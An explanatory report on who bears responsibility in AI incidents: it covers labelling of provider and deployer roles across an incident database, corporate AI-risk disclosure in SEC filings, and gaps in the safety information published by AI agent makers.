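*Whose Risks Count?* uses public databases of AI incidents, which rely heavily on press coverage. Merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to label each one, following the EU AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. The model also looked for an upstream provider, the supplier of the part that failed or through which the harm occurred.

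Each party counts as named, described or unknown. "Described" means the report refers to a specific organisation without naming it, such as "a US regional bank". Every label needs a supporting quotation, and the model may not use general knowledge to fill gaps.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital's note-taking software, made by "a small medical software company", left out a patient's allergy. The coding would look like this:

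| Firm | Details in the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its name | Deployer, named |
| Software firm | "A small medical software company" | Provider, described |
| Laboratory | None | Upstream provider, unknown |
| Cloud company | None | No separate role for a host |

The AI model's labels closely matched a human coder's on 100 incidents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). A second AI model agreed with the first less consistently about deployers (0.66 to 0.84) than about providers (0.86 to 0.92). It may be harder to tell from news reports who was using a system than who made it.

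The paper does not report how often the three parties were different firms or how often each was unknown, but the researchers have published the labels, so others could count them. It does report that in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use (45%), the records name no provider or deployer. Many scams leave no trace of the tool used.

The researchers also checked whether including upstream providers would change their results on corporate disclosure, which cover 1,901 incidents. Doing so added 53 incidents, mostly through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. This figure understates how many incidents involved a separate supplier, because it leaves out those already in the sample and covers only companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic are not registered, although OpenAI had more incidents than any registered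 company except Alphabet.

News reports may leave out a supplier that was part of the chain, and reporters are more likely to recognise a famous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-known laboratory's models contributed to 20 incidents and little-known suppliers' models to 200. If reporters identify the laboratory half the time and the other suppliers one time in 20, a database will show 10 incidents for the laboratory and 10 for the others combined. Counts of named suppliers can therefore be badly misleading about which firms' models contribute to the most incidents.

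### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. But leaving a risk out is safer for a company than misdescribing it, because investors cannot sue over a pure omission under one of the main anti-fraud rules.

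For each of the 1,901 incidents, the researchers compared the company's filings from before and after the event. In 950 cases, or 50%, neither the earlier nor the later filings mentioned that kind of risk. Both did in 845, only the later filings did in 99, and only the earlier filings did in 7. The share of incidents with no mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Disclosure also varied with a company's role:

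| Role in the incident | Share with the risk disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Provider only | 58% |
| Provider and deployer | 38% |
| Deployer only | 24% |

The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss the risks of a system that its provider can change without telling them. But eight of the companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 54% of their incidents, and the other 137 in 17%. If the 137 include most of the pure deployers, other differences between the two groups may partly explain the low disclosure rate for deployers.

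Disclosure depended even more on the kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers attribute this gap to companies disclosing harms that may cost them money. Less reliable public debate gives no particular person grounds to sue, unlike an injury to a patient.

The researchers counted even very general warnings as disclosure. For example, they treated the warning in Microsoft's January 2023 filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as covering false statements that Bing Chat made in long conversations. An investor could not have learned from that warning that the chatbot ran on another company's model or which firm had tested it. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led companies to revise their disclosures to mention the product, technology or harm involved, and companies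 reported only 33 of the incidents themselves.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly et al., 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, such as losing access to an essential model from another company. Under that definition, an integrator that depended on Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it in June might have had to tell its investors. The paper also proposes a regular section on AI dependencies in annual reports and an end to rules that let large private firms avoid public reporting. Annual reports would then show more of the supply chain, but investors would still need the contracts to see who must test what.

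### What the makers of AI agents publish

Product documentation is a more natural place to explain safety work than a financial filing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines public information on 45 items for each of 30 widely used AI agents. Nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Items with no information found | 227 of 1,350 (17%) |
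| Safety items with no public information | 135 of 240 (56%) |
| Agents with a safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The last figure matters most for joint deployments. Staufer and colleagues recorded facts about each agent rather than the model inside it, so they did not count a laboratory's report on its model. For the other 26 agents, a customer may have the laboratory's report but no published test of the finished product.

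None of the Index's six categories covers how an agent's maker and its model supplier divide safety duties, so the scores are only indirect evidence about this. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions chose agents by different criteria, so comparing their results cannot show whether companies have become more open.

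A company may also have run tests without publishing them. When Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, 23% responded and only four sent substantive comments.
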